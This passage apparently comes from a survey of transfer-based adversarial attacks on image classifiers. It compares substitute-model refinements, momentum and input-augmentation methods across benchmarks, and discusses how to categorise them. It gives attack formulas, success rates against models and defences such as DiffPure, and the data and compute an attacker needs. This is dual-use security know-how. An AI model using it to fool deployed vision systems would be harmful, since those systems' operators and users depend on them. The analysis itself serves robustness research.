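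Computing the trace exactly for a photograph would take a number of backward passes proportional to its 150,528 colour values, so Zhu and colleagues estimate it from one random direction per image. They fine-tune the substitute for 20 epochs (passes through the data) on the ImageNet training images, minimising the usual classification loss plus 6 times $L_{DCG}$. Each epoch took 8 hours on a Tesla V100 graphics card, or about 160 hours in total.

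Using the fine-tuned ResNet-50 as the substitute raised the success rate of a ten-step attack from 53.00% to 98.26% on VGG-19 and from 3.82% to 58.46% on ViT. SGM, the best rival method on ViT, reached 18.82%. Three other substitutes gave similar results. With DenseNet-121, for example, the success rate on ViT was 58.04%.

By Bayes' rule, the gradient that DRA aims for differs from even a perfect classifier's gradient by the gradient of $\log p_D(x)$, where $p_D(x)$ is the density of the image $x$ among images of all classes. DRA therefore teaches the substitute something about what real images look like, which the substitute doesn't need for classification.

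### LGV and MoreBayesian: many versions of one network

LGV ("large geometric vicinity") produces dozens of networks from a single training run, whereas RFA and DRA each produce one. Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022) took a trained ResNet-50 and trained it for another 5 to 10 epochs at a high, constant learning rate. The learning rate sets the size of each weight update. Training normally ends with a low rate so that the weights can settle, while a high rate keeps them moving through the surrounding region. LGV saves the weights four times per epoch, which gives 40 snapshots in 10 epochs. Each attack step uses the gradient of one randomly chosen snapshot, so it takes no more computation than a step on a single network.

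LGV raised the success rate of I-FGSM from 16.6% to 67.8% on VGG-19 and from 5.3% to 25.3% on Inception v3. Adding random noise to the original weights raised success on VGG-19 to only 22.7%.

MoreBayesian draws its networks from a probability distribution. Training gives one set of weights, but many others would fit the training data about as well, and a Bayesian model assigns a probability to each of them. This distribution is the posterior, $p(w|D)$, where $w$ stands for the weights and $D$ for the training data. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, approximate it with a Gaussian distribution and derive a fine-tuning procedure from the same theory. The attack samples several networks and raises their average loss:

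$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} L(f_{w_m}(x+\delta), y), \qquad w_m \sim p(w|D)$$

Here $M$ is the number of sampled networks. The posterior comes from a single fine-tuning run, so the attacker doesn't need to train the networks separately. The paper reported an average success rate on ImageNet about 19 percentage points above the best earlier methods. A follow-up, *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* (2023), extends the Bayesian treatment to the input, which amounts to attacking infinitely many substitutes with input augmentations.

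In TA-Bench, Li and colleagues compared all four methods on ResNet-50. The table shows the average accuracy of the victim models, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The stronger back-end adds four input augmentations and a form of momentum to I-FGSM.

| Substitute | Plain I-FGSM | Stronger back-end |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged ResNet-50 | 87.8% | 35.7% |
| RFA | 47.5% | 43.0% |
| DRA | 48.6% | 51.1% |
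| LGV | 74.8% | 31.8% |
| MoreBayesian | 63.4% | 27.1% |

RFA and DRA help most with plain I-FGSM. With the stronger back-end they do worse than the unchanged network, possibly because robust training and input augmentation provide much the same benefit. That can't fully explain DRA's result, because the augmentations made its attack slightly weaker in absolute terms. LGV and MoreBayesian help with both back-ends. All these results come from one substitute architecture, so they don't show whether the same would be true for a vision transformer.

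### Later methods and their scores in 2026

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes several newer ways to change the substitute:

- **DSM** (dark surrogate model) trains a new network to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. For a photo of a husky, the teacher might give 90% to "husky", 8% to "wolf" and almost nothing to "teapot". These small probabilities, known as dark knowledge, carry information about which classes look alike. DSM enriches them with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another.
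- **MTA** (meta-transfer attack) trains directly for transfer. It adjusts a network so that adversarial images made on it raise the loss of one or more existing models.
- **Model alignment** fine-tunes the substitute to bring its predictions closer to those of a "witness", a model that somebody trained independently.
- **AWT** (adversarial weight tuning) adjusts the weights during the attack itself, using the adversarial images. It looks for a smoother model and for broad peaks in the loss.

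The table gives success rates, and the averages again leave out ResNet-50.

| Method | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin | Average of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM alone | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% | 33.1% |
| MTA | 89.8% | 68.8% | 20.4% | 33.6% | 45.2% |
| DSM | 96.5% | 74.9% | 28.4% | 55.8% | 56.3% |
| Model alignment | 95.8% | 83.5% | 38.4% | 70.9% | 63.6% |
| AWT | 91.5% | 86.5% | 60.0% | 81.3% | 72.4% |
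| DRA | 96.8% | 95.0% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 85.8% |

MTA has the most direct objective but the lowest average score of the five training methods. It does well on convolutional networks but adds little on transformers, which would be expected if it had learned to fool only models like those it trained against. For MTA and DSM, Wang and colleagues used networks already trained with those methods instead of their usual ResNet-50, so the choice of network may also have affected the scores.

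DRA's lead is largest against defences. It fools DiffPure, which uses an image generator to remove perturbations, 75.3% of the time, compared with 13.3% for MI-FGSM and 49.2% for AWT. DRA ranks first in this comparison but does much worse under TA-Bench's stronger back-end.

Wang and colleagues classify LGV and MoreBayesian as ensemble attacks. They list VGG-16 and Inception-v3 among the substitute models for that group, so scores on those two networks may not measure transfer. On ViT and Swin, LGV scored 28.0% and 55.9%, about the same as DSM. MoreBayesian scored 53.7% and 82.1%, close to AWT.

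### Why a retrained substitute might transfer better

Springer and colleagues explain RFA by the features that networks share. A feature is an image pattern that part of a network responds to, and it is robust if small changes to the image barely affect that response. Ordinary networks also use fragile features, which differ from one network to another. In this account, a slightly robust substitute does not use the most fragile features, so an attack on it has to disturb patterns that many networks use. A very robust substitute also does not use features that ordinary victims depend on, so transfer falls again.

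To test this, Springer and colleagues altered 990 images so that the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50 responded to each as it did to one of ten target images. They then measured the cosine similarity between the victim models' responses to the altered and target images, which is 1 when the responses point in the same direction. On VGG-16, the similarity rose from 0.33 with an ordinary ResNet-50 to 0.53 at $\epsilon = 0.1$, then fell back to 0.33 at $\epsilon = 5$. On ViT, the corresponding values were 0.07, 0.20 and 0.09.

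These peaks roughly match the peaks in targeted success. But the test is itself a transfer attack, aimed at an inner layer instead of the output, so the two measures would probably rise and fall together whatever the cause. The finding that transfer affects the whole layer, not just a few sensitive outputs, is more informative.

Another explanation is that I-FGSM overfits to narrow peaks in the substitute's loss, and a smoother network has broader peaks, which are more likely to overlap with the victim's. Gubri and colleagues plotted the loss in the plane through a clean image and two adversarial versions of it, one made on LGV and one on the original network, and averaged the plots over 500 images. The original network had a sharp peak, while LGV had a broad one that largely coincided with the high-loss region of a ResNet-50 victim.

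DRA also fits this explanation because $L_{DCG}$ penalises steep gradients, so it is hard to tell whether DRA works because it follows the data distribution or because it smooths the network. Zhu and colleagues found that a detector of unfamiliar images flagged DRA's adversarial images more readily than ordinary ones, which supports the data-distribution explanation but doesn't rule out smoothing. Fine-tuning with the gradient penalty alone would help to separate the two.

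Transfer must depend on more than smoothness, though. Adversarial training with a larger $\epsilon$ should make a network even smoother, but beyond a certain point it makes transfer worse. Gubri and colleagues point out that a completely flat loss would leave the attack with no gradient to follow.

Their own explanation is that transfer depends on flatness in weight space, meaning that small changes to a network's weights barely affect its loss. They measured the sharpest curvature of the loss as 558 for the original network, 168 for individual snapshots and 30 for a network with the average of all the snapshots' weights. The averaged network reached 42.4% on VGG-19, against 16.6% for the original. But individual snapshots transferred less well than the original despite being flatter, so flatness alone is not enough for good transfer.

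Variety among the snapshots seems to matter about as much. Using all of them instead of their average raised success on VGG-19 from 42.4% to 67.8%, which is half of LGV's total gain on that model. On Inception v3, the same change accounted for about two thirds of the gain. The kind of variety also matters. Gubri and colleagues took the differences between one network's snapshots and their average, and added them to the averaged weights of an independently trained network. This beat adding random differences by 8.6 percentage points on average. MoreBayesian also attacks many versions of one network, so its results are consistent with a benefit from variety.

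### What the attacker must have

The table lists what each TA-Bench method requires in addition to an ordinary trained network.

| Method | Data | Work before the attack | Networks used per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFA | labelled training images | adversarial training | one |
| DRA | labelled training images | 20 epochs, about 160 hours on one V100 | one |
| LGV | labelled training images | 5 to 10 epochs | one, drawn from up to 40 snapshots |
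| MoreBayesian | labelled training images | one fine-tuning run | several |

The training is done only once. With RFA, DRA or LGV, attacking each image then takes about as much computation as an ordinary attack. MoreBayesian takes more per image because each step averages over several networks, and so does AWT because it adjusts weights during every attack. DSM also needs a teacher model, MTA needs at least one existing model to train against, and model alignment needs a witness model.

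A week on one rented graphics card would be enough for DRA, and an attacker who finds a suitable network online needs neither the data nor the training time. Springer and colleagues got their robust ResNet-50s this way.

The benchmarks don't cover victim models trained on private data, which are a harder case. The nearest evidence is Springer and colleagues' test on CLIP, which was trained on captioned images rather than ImageNet's labels. Their best substitute made CLIP predict the attacker's class for 26.7% of the images, compared with 0.4% with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the substitute.

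## Where the line between gradient computation and substitute training falls

SGM and DRA differ in four ways. SGM leaves the weights unchanged, works during the attack, needs no training images and must be repeated for every image. DRA fine-tunes the weights only once, before the attack, using ImageNet's training images. Any of these differences could mark the boundary between gradient computation and substitute model training. Li and colleagues did not have to choose one for TA-Bench, because nearly all the methods they tested would be classified the same way whichever difference they used. The choice does affect how IAA, MUP and AWT are classified, but TA-Bench leaves out these three methods.

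### IAA: fitting settings instead of weights

Zhu, Sun and Li (2022) introduced the intrinsic adversarial attack (IAA) in *Rethinking Adversarial Transferability from a Data Distribution Perspective*. They noticed that adding a little random noise to some images makes them fool several models, and that adversarial examples made from these images transfer much better than others. They hypothesized that such images lie where real images are rare, which is also where DRA is meant to push an image.

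Unlike DRA, IAA keeps the trained weights. It replaces each ReLU with softplus, the smooth function whose derivative ConBP uses, and multiplies the residual modules by a factor $\lambda$. According to Wang and colleagues, IAA then chooses $\lambda$ and the sharpness $\beta$ of the softplus by Bayesian optimisation, a search that uses the settings tried so far to pick the next one. The goal is to bring the attack's direction closer to the gradient of the data distribution.

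IAA looks like ConBP and SGM combined, but it also changes the forward pass, so the network's predictions change too. Although it trains no weights in the usual sense, its search adjusts a small number of settings much as fine-tuning adjusts millions of weights.

### MUP: deleting weights for each image

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Better Transferability via Masking Unimportant Parameters*, borrowed from network pruning, which shrinks a network by removing weights it hardly uses. They reasoned that an attack can overfit to such weights, so it should ignore them. At every step, their method, MUP, estimates how much the loss would change if each weight $\theta_i$ were zero:

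$$V_i = \left|\theta_i \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}\right|$$

A weight of 0.5 with a derivative of 0.02 scores 0.01, while a weight of 0.01 with a derivative of 3 scores 0.03, so MUP would remove the larger weight first. It sets the lowest-scoring 15% to 30% of the weights to zero, depending on the substitute, and computes the image gradient using the remaining weights. The next step starts again from the full network. Scoring all the weights takes one extra backward pass per step.

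With DenseNet-121 as the substitute, MUP raised the average success rate of MI-FGSM on nine victims from 48.6% to 59.9%. Yang and colleagues also tried ranking the weights by size alone, which would give the same mask for every image. They found no benefit and concluded that the mask has to depend on the image. If so, MUP could not be moved to a preparation stage. But ranking by size also discards all information about the loss, so a better test would average the scores $V_i$ over many images and use the result as a fixed mask.

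*RaPA* (2025), which prunes weights at random for targeted attacks, attributes poor transfer to almost the opposite cause, perturbations that rely too heavily on a small set of important weights. Both methods delete weights from a trained network, so they pose the same classification problem whichever explanation is right.

### AWT: fine-tuning on a single image

AWT goes further and runs gradient descent on the weights while the attack is under way. In the version that Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning*, describe, each step has two halves. The first adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the clean image and on the current adversarial one:

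$$L_{AWT} = L(f'(x_t), y) + L(f'(x), y)$$

The second changes the image to raise the loss again. Because the substitute is repeatedly updated to resist the perturbation, the perturbation has to work against a slightly different network at each step. To keep the loss smooth, AWT first moves the weights slightly in the direction that increases $L_{AWT}$ and computes the update there. AWT restores the original weights after attacking each image.

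AWT is fine-tuning with a training set of one image and its altered copy. Chen and colleagues present it as an alternative to methods such as DRA, which need data resembling the victim's training data. They also call it the first method to combine gradient-based and model-based attacks, so by their account it belongs in both categories.

Most of AWT's strength comes from how it computes gradients. It computes image gradients in much the same way as PGN, an earlier attack that averages gradients over points near the current image and leaves the substitute's weights fixed. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the average success rate on the twelve models and defences other than the substitute is 33.1% for MI-FGSM, 68.2% for PGN and 72.4% for AWT. Weight tuning would then account for only about 4 of the 39 points by which AWT beats MI-FGSM. It helps more on ViT, where AWT beats PGN by about 10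 points both in this benchmark and in Chen and colleagues' own test. Comparing AWT with DSM or model alignment, which were run with plain MI-FGSM, therefore overstates the benefit of weight tuning, because most of AWT's gain comes from gradient averaging.

### What each criterion does with the hard cases

| Method | Weights | Main work | Images needed besides the one attacked | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
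| LinBP | unchanged | during the attack | none | for every image |
| IAA | unchanged, but activations and module sizes change | before the attack | yes, to guide the search | once |
| MUP | some set to zero | during the attack | none | for every image |
| AWT | fine-tuned, then restored | during the attack | none | for every image |

LinBP counts as gradient computation under all four criteria. The attacker does have to choose a starting layer for LinBP, and a masking ratio for MUP, but one small test on public models is enough to choose either. The criterion based on weights groups IAA with SGM, and MUP and AWT with DRA. The other three criteria group IAA with DRA, and MUP and AWT with SGM.

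Taken literally, Li and colleagues' definition of substitute model training would give yet another grouping, with only AWT counted as training. MUP and IAA would both count as gradient computation, because MUP deletes weights without training any and IAA replaces components.

For somebody planning or testing an attack, whether the work happens before or during the attack probably matters more than whether it changes the weights. An attacker who prepares a network beforehand can reuse it, share it and combine it with other attacks. MUP and AWT produce a different network for every image, so images processed together can't share one set of weights. The need for data is a less reliable criterion, since an attacker who downloads an already prepared network doesn't need any.

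### The case for a single category

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* by putting SGM, LinBP, RFA, IAA and DSM into one category, "surrogate refinement". In all five, they argue, the attacker replaces the substitute $f$ with a refined version $f'$ and then attacks as usual:

$$g_t = \nabla_x L(f'(x_t), y)$$

They also think these methods are all meant to make the substitute smoother. RFA and DSM do so through training, and the others do so through the network's design.

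Wang and colleagues likewise have one "model-related" class, which contains SGM, LinBP, IAA, MUP, DSM, DRA and AWT. One advantage of this grouping is that it compares gradient-computation and substitute-training methods under similar conditions. IAA averages 43.7% on the twelve other models and defences, and MUP 42.3%, barely more than the 42.1% of SGM and LinBP. DRA reaches 85.8%, a gap that would not appear if SGM were compared only with other gradient methods.

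Merging the two classes still leaves hard cases, now at the boundary with ensemble attacks. Wang and colleagues place LGV and MoreBayesian among the ensemble attacks, although both fine-tune a substitute, as DRA does. LGV and MUP both vary the substitute at each step, LGV by using a different snapshot of the weights and MUP by using a different mask, yet they are in different classes.

Merging the two categories also presents methods as alternatives when they could be combined. An attacker can apply SGM to a network fine-tuned with DRA, because SGM changes the backward pass and DRA changes the weights. A ranking that lists SGM below DRA doesn't show whether adding SGM would improve attacks made with the DRA-tuned network.

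### Is an altered gradient always the gradient of some model?

The formula for surrogate refinement fits RFA, DSM and IAA exactly, since each produces a complete network $f'$ with its own predictions and gradient. It also fits MUP, if $f'$ may change from step to step. SGM and LinBP are different because they take the forward pass from one network and the backward pass from what seems to be another. One can use calculus to check whether a single model has the resulting gradient.

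With one residual block and a loss that adds up the outputs, SGM's gradient is the true gradient of a network whose module is multiplied by $\gamma$. With two blocks, this can fail, as a small example shows.

Take an image of two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with $x_1$ positive. The first block adds $x_1$ to the second value, which becomes $x_1 + x_2$. The second block passes this sum through a ReLU and adds the result to the first value, which serves as the loss:

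$$L = x_1 + \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2)$$

SGM with $\gamma = 0.5$ halves the gradient each time it passes through a module.

| Region | Ordinary gradient | SGM gradient |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ below 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| $x_1 + x_2$ above 0 | (2, 1) | (1.25, 0.5) |

If the image moves from (1, −1) to (2, −2) just below the line $x_1 + x_2 = 0$ and returns just above it, the ordinary gradient gives a rise in loss of 1 on the way out and a fall of 1 on the way back. SGM's gradient gives a rise of 1 but a fall of only 0.75, so the loss would be 0.25 higher when the image is back where it started. A model has only one loss for each image, so no model with a continuous loss can have SGM's gradient everywhere.

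The merged category can still be defended with the weaker claim that, at any single image, the altered gradient equals the gradient of some model. This holds because a linear model can have any weights. The $f'$ in the formula may then have to change at every step, and it may not be a useful classifier. The attack also uses only the signs of the gradient, which another model could share even if the sizes differ. But a definition this loose would cover almost any change to the gradient, including momentum, which Zhao and colleagues put in another category.

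The mixture of two networks also seems to have practical value in LinBP. In Guo and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, the success rate of I-FGSM with LinBP was about 15 points higher than that of I-FGSM on a network with its later ReLUs deleted and no fine-tuning, though the two linear versions may not have dropped exactly the same ReLUs. Unlike the attack on the network without ReLUs, LinBP starts its backward pass from the errors of a network that still classifies well, a difference left out when LinBP is described as an attack on a more linear $f'$.

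### What happens to the substitute as a classifier

Zhao and colleagues also tested how each refinement affects the substitute itself. They crafted adversarial images on ResNet-50 to attack DenseNet-121, starting from 5,000 images that both networks and two others had classified correctly. The original ResNet-50 therefore has 100% accuracy on these images.

SGM and LinBP normally don't change predictions, so Zhao and colleagues also applied both changes in the forward pass. The table gives three of their measures of the substitute. GradCAM highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction, and "confidence drop" is the average fall in confidence when the network is given only those parts. "Divergence" measures how far the substitute's output is from the victim's.

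| Refinement | Success on DenseNet-121 | Substitute's accuracy | Confidence drop | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 100.0% | 8.4 | 14.8 |
| SGM | 90.3% | 100.0% | 8.4 | 14.8 |
| LinBP | 98.1% | 100.0% | 8.4 | 14.8 |
| DSM | 95.7% | 97.6% | 7.6 | 15.9 |
| RFA | 99.1% | 96.4% | 14.2 | 16.0 |
| IAA | 99.5% | 34.9% | 29.5 | 22.4 |

IAA's substitute misclassifies almost two thirds of the clean images, yet its attacks transfer best. A good substitute evidently doesn't have to classify well or give outputs like the victim's. This qualifies the lesson from Guo and colleagues' experiment, in which deleting ReLUs lowered accuracy and weakened one-step attacks. IAA tunes its settings to improve the gradient's direction, which can apparently remain useful even when the predictions are wrong.

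The table also gives a reason to keep the categories apart, since SGM and LinBP leave the substitute unchanged, while RFA, DSM and IAA turn it into a different classifier. Classifying by this difference would put IAA with the training methods, as the timing criterion does.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, however. Zhao and colleagues report that SGM and LinBP changed the measures only after the second decimal place. That is surprising for LinBP, which in their set-up ignores the ReLUs from the third of ResNet-50's four stages onwards. Removing these ReLUs from the forward pass should damage predictions, as it did in Guo and colleagues' VGG-19, and even IAA's milder replacement of ReLU is accompanied by a large loss of accuracy. Perhaps the methods' modifications were not fully applied in the forward pass. If so, the 100% follows from the design of the two methods and is not new evidence.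 SGM's success rate also differs without explanation, at 90.3% here but 79.1% in the paper's main results for the same substitute, victim and budget.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that transferability correlates negatively with the other properties. Six rows are weak evidence for this, however. LinBP gains 18.5 points without changing the substitute, and DSM gains 16 while slightly reducing the confidence drop. IAA's first place is also uncertain, because three methods score above 98% on DenseNet-121, too close to the maximum to rank them reliably. On ViT, which is harder to attack, RFA reaches 63.1% and IAA 50.2%. When the perturbation budget is reduced to 8/255, RFA also beats IAA on DenseNet-121, by 92.9% to 91.2%.

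### Unequal testing in TA-Bench

Keeping the categories apart has led to uneven testing. Li and colleagues ran their gradient methods on between three and ten substitutes, but ran all four training methods only on ResNet-50. They followed the training methods' official code, which uses that network, and left other architectures to future work. Computing time may also discourage wider tests. A gradient method needs only a code change for each new substitute, whereas fine-tuning the other nine networks with DRA would take over 1,400 hours at the same rate as for ResNet-50.

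The best results in the two categories are therefore not comparable. Under TA-Bench's stronger back-end, the best training method, MoreBayesian, lowers average victim accuracy to 27.1% from ResNet-50. The best gradient method, SE, lowers it to 18.6% from DeiT-B, a vision transformer. SE obtains predictions from the transformer's intermediate blocks as well as from its last one. Without either method, the two substitutes give similar victim accuracies, 35.7% and 36.6%. SE may suit transformers well, and TA-Bench doesn't show how MoreBayesian would perform on DeiT-B. A direct comparison is possible on ResNet-50, where MoreBayesian lowers accuracy to 27.1% and SGM lowers it to 32.0%.

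SE is a borderline case. Wang and colleagues test a version with a refinement module and use networks trained for the purpose, so that version would no longer count as a change to a fixed model.

Merging categories doesn't guarantee broader tests. Zhao and colleagues used ResNet-50 as the substitute for all five of their surrogate refinement methods, because SGM requires skip connections and they wanted the substitute to be the same for every method. Their comparison is fairer than TA-Bench's, but it leaves out all other substitute architectures, including transformers.

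## Input augmentation and the optimiser: one category or two

Without changing the substitute model, an attacker can change two parts of the attack loop: the image that enters the network and the rule that turns gradients into pixel changes. TA-Bench puts both kinds of change in one category, "input augmentation and optimizer", while most other classifications have a category for each. Many of the strongest recent attacks average gradients over several altered copies of the image, and these are hard to classify under either scheme.

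### Momentum and looking ahead

MI-FGSM keeps a running sum of past gradients and takes its step from the sum:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(f'(x_t), y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f'(x_t), y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(g_{t+1})\right)$$

The decay factor $\mu$ is usually 1, and dividing each gradient by its $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of absolute values) gives every step equal weight. If the scaled gradient for one colour value is 5, then 4, then −3, I-FGSM raises the value twice and then lowers it. The running sum is 5, then 9, then 6, so MI-FGSM raises the value all three times.

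NI-FGSM uses Nesterov's accelerated gradient, which measures the gradient at $x_t + \alpha\mu g_t$, slightly ahead of the current image in the direction of the momentum. Wang, Lin and colleagues questioned whether the whole running sum of past gradients is the best way to choose that point in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (2021). Their PI-FGSM uses only the gradient from the previous step, $\tilde{g}_{t-1}$, and measures the next one at $x_t + \alpha\tilde{g}_{t-1}$. With Inception v3 as the substitute and Inception v4 as the victim, the success rate was 44.5% for MI-FGSM, 51.9% for NI-FGSM and 60.2% for PI-FGSM.

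Zhao and colleagues, in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, confirmed that using fewer past gradients to look ahead improves transfer, which fell as they raised the number from 1 (PI) to 100 (NI). They also found that all three attacks peak within about 10 steps and can get worse after that.

In TA-Bench, where attacks run for 100 steps, momentum helps, but the three versions tested perform almost equally. Average victim accuracy is 91.58% for I-FGSM, which has no momentum, compared with 87.64% for both MI and PI and 87.79% for NI.

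### Two attacks called PI-FGSM

In TA-Bench and in Zhao and colleagues' paper, PI-FGSM is the pre-gradient guided attack just described. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the same abbreviation means *patch-wise* iterative FGSM, an unrelated method. Patch-wise PI takes larger steps, so some colour values run past the budget. If the accumulated change to a value is 20 levels and the budget is 16, ordinary clipping discards the extra 4. The patch-wise attack uses such overflows to push the surrounding pixels in the same direction:

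$$x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left(x_t + \beta\frac{\epsilon}{T}\,\text{sign}(g_t) + \gamma\,\text{sign}(W * C)\right)$$

Here $g_t$ is the current gradient without momentum, $T$ is the number of steps, $\beta$ enlarges the step, $C$ holds the overflows, $W$ is a kernel that spreads them over neighbouring pixels, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the extra push.

The two attacks also have different strengths. Patch-wise PI fools the DiffPure defence 38.3% of the time, against 13.3% for MI, but it does worse than MI on Swin (20.6% against 28.1%). A score for "PI-FGSM" from the 2026 benchmark therefore does not measure the attack of that name in TA-Bench.

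### Changing the image before each gradient

Input augmentation replaces the image $x_t$ with a transformed version $T(x_t)$ and computes

$$g_t = \nabla_x L(f'(T(x_t)), y)$$

The attack backpropagates the gradient through the transformation to the original pixels. The idea comes from data augmentation in training. A perturbation that still works after its image has been resized or moved should depend less on the details of one network. Methods of this kind are usually compared with four early ones.

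- **DI** (diverse inputs) resizes and pads the image at random. In one standard setting, it does so with probability 0.5, enlarging a 299-pixel image to a random size of up to 329 pixels and padding it to 330.
- **TI** (translation-invariant) averages gradients over shifted images. To save time, its usual version computes one gradient and blurs it with a kernel, which gives nearly the same result if the network responds to a shifted image with a shifted gradient.
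- **SI** (scale-invariant) averages gradients over darker copies of the image, with pixel values multiplied by 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16.
- **Admix** adds a faint image from another class, keeps the original label, and also applies SI's scaling.

Newer methods change parts of the image separately. SIA (structure invariant attack) cuts the image into blocks and applies a random transformation to each, while BSR (block shuffle and rotation) shuffles and rotates the blocks. L2T (learn to transform) learns which combination of transformations to use at each step.

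The table gives success rates from the 2026 benchmark, where ResNet-50 is the substitute and every augmentation runs on top of MI-FGSM. DEM is a variant of DI that averages gradients over several resized copies. As before, the averages leave out the substitute.

| Method | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin | DiffPure | Average of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM alone | 57.9% | 14.5% | 28.1% | 13.3% | 33.1% |
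| TI | 57.9% | 15.3% | 19.0% | 32.3% | 33.9% |
| SI | 70.2% | 24.5% | 43.5% | 17.7% | 43.5% |
| DI | 71.0% | 27.5% | 45.3% | 19.9% | 45.6% |
| Admix | 79.9% | 32.5% | 58.2% | 20.7% | 53.0% |
| DEM | 93.1% | 48.2% | 71.4% | 35.6% | 65.5% |
| SIA | 94.3% | 50.0% | 83.6% | 27.8% | 68.8% |
| BSR | 96.8% | 54.3% | 84.7% | 32.4% | 71.9% |
| L2T | 95.1% | 63.2% | 86.4% | 42.1% | 74.5% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 90.6% | 96.3% | 88.9% | 90.4% |

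OPS, which has the highest score of any untargeted attack in the benchmark, combines transformations with random perturbations of the image.

TI gains almost nothing on average but, like patch-wise PI, it is strong on DiffPure and weak on Swin. Both methods spread the perturbation over neighbouring pixels, which probably matters more here than Wang and colleagues' classification of TI as an input transformation and PI as a gradient-based attack.

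### Searching for flat regions

Another group of methods looks for an image whose neighbours also have a high loss. The reasoning is the same as for LGV, that broad peaks in the loss transfer better than narrow ones. RAP (reverse adversarial perturbation) maximises the lowest loss in the neighbourhood:

$$\max_{x^{adv}} \; \min_{x' \text{ near } x^{adv}} L(f'(x'), y)$$

PGN, from *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023), penalises steep gradients instead. Its objective is

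$$\max_{x^{adv}} \; \left[L(f'(x^{adv}), y) - \lambda \|\nabla L(f'(x_i), y)\|_2\right]$$

where $x_i$ is a random point near the current image. The gradient of the penalty involves the loss's second derivatives (the Hessian), which would be too expensive to compute. PGN estimates their effect from the ordinary gradients at two nearby points. If $u$ is the direction of the gradient at $x_i$ and $h$ is a small distance, the slope's rate of change along $u$ is roughly $[\nabla L(x_i) - \nabla L(x_i - hu)]/h$. Subtracting $\lambda$ times this from the gradient at $x_i$ gives

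$$(1-\delta)\,\nabla L(x_i) + \delta\,\nabla L(x_i - hu), \qquad \delta = \lambda/h$$

When $\delta$ is 0.5, the penalty reduces to averaging the gradients at two points, one slightly downhill from the other. PGN then averages the result over several random choices of $x_i$.

*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling* (Qiu, Duan and colleagues, 2024) proposed the attack that the 2026 benchmark lists as MEF (maximin expected flatness). The attack scores each candidate by $E - \lambda\sigma$, where $E$ is the average loss at nearby points and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those losses. With $\lambda = 1$, two points around a sharp peak with losses of 9 and 1 have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 4, so the score is 1. Two points around a broader peak with losses of 7 and 5 have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, so the score is 5.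 The broader peak scores higher although its highest loss is lower.

With a budget of 16 levels, MEF draws 20 random points within 32 levels of the current image at each step. It moves each point by up to 2.4 levels in a direction estimated to give a worse score, then averages the 20 gradients and adds momentum. It estimates the direction from gradients already computed in the two previous steps, so the move needs no extra passes through the network.

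Qiu and colleagues present RAP and PGN as special cases of their method. The proof for PGN assumes a small neighbourhood, but in their experiments PGN samples points up to 48 levels away, three times the budget. The result therefore shows that the methods are similar more than that they are equivalent. Flatness is also a limited goal, because an image can lie in a flat region where the loss is low. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) describes keeping the loss high while making it flat as a significant challenge for RAP and PGN.

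The table gives scores from the 2026 benchmark for attacks that Wang and colleagues call gradient-based.

| Method | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin | DiffPure | Average of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI | 57.9% | 14.5% | 28.1% | 13.3% | 33.1% |
| NI | 66.5% | 15.4% | 29.7% | 12.7% | 35.0% |
| GNP | 68.9% | 16.9% | 36.4% | 14.1% | 38.9% |
| PI (patch-wise) | 74.9% | 16.3% | 20.6% | 38.3% | 40.2% |
| VT | 70.8% | 31.9% | 53.5% | 22.9% | 48.8% |
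| RAP | 87.8% | 23.8% | 53.7% | 21.0% | 49.8% |
| EMI | 84.7% | 25.2% | 53.1% | 19.1% | 50.9% |
| GRA | 84.6% | 46.3% | 70.9% | 41.3% | 65.4% |
| PGN | 88.7% | 50.1% | 73.6% | 44.5% | 68.2% |
| MEF | 95.3% | 68.4% | 88.3% | 44.3% | 75.7% |

Most of PGN's strength seems to come from averaging gradients over random neighbours, judging by its scores against two related attacks. GNP (gradient norm penalty) penalises the gradient norm much as PGN does, but Wang and colleagues don't mention any such averaging when they describe it. It beats MI by 6 points, while PGN beats MI by 35. GRA (gradient relevance attack) averages gradients over random neighbours without the penalty and comes within 3 points of PGN. The three attacks also differ in other settings, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

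### The case for one category and the case for two

Li and colleagues put input augmentation and the optimiser in one category because both work on any architecture, unlike SGM or PNA. They also argue by analogy with ordinary training, where researchers usually test a new network design with a full recipe, including a good optimiser and several kinds of data augmentation. They think attacks should get a full recipe too, and they treat the two groups together as the back-end on which other methods run.

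Zhao and colleagues separate "gradient stabilization" from "input augmentation" because the two act on different parts of the attack loop. Gradient stabilization attacks add gradients from other steps, while input augmentation attacks change the image. The inventors of many of these methods also describe their own work this way. *Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2023), for instance, separates gradient optimisation from input transformation and ensembles, and notes that the latter two are built on top of gradient optimisation.

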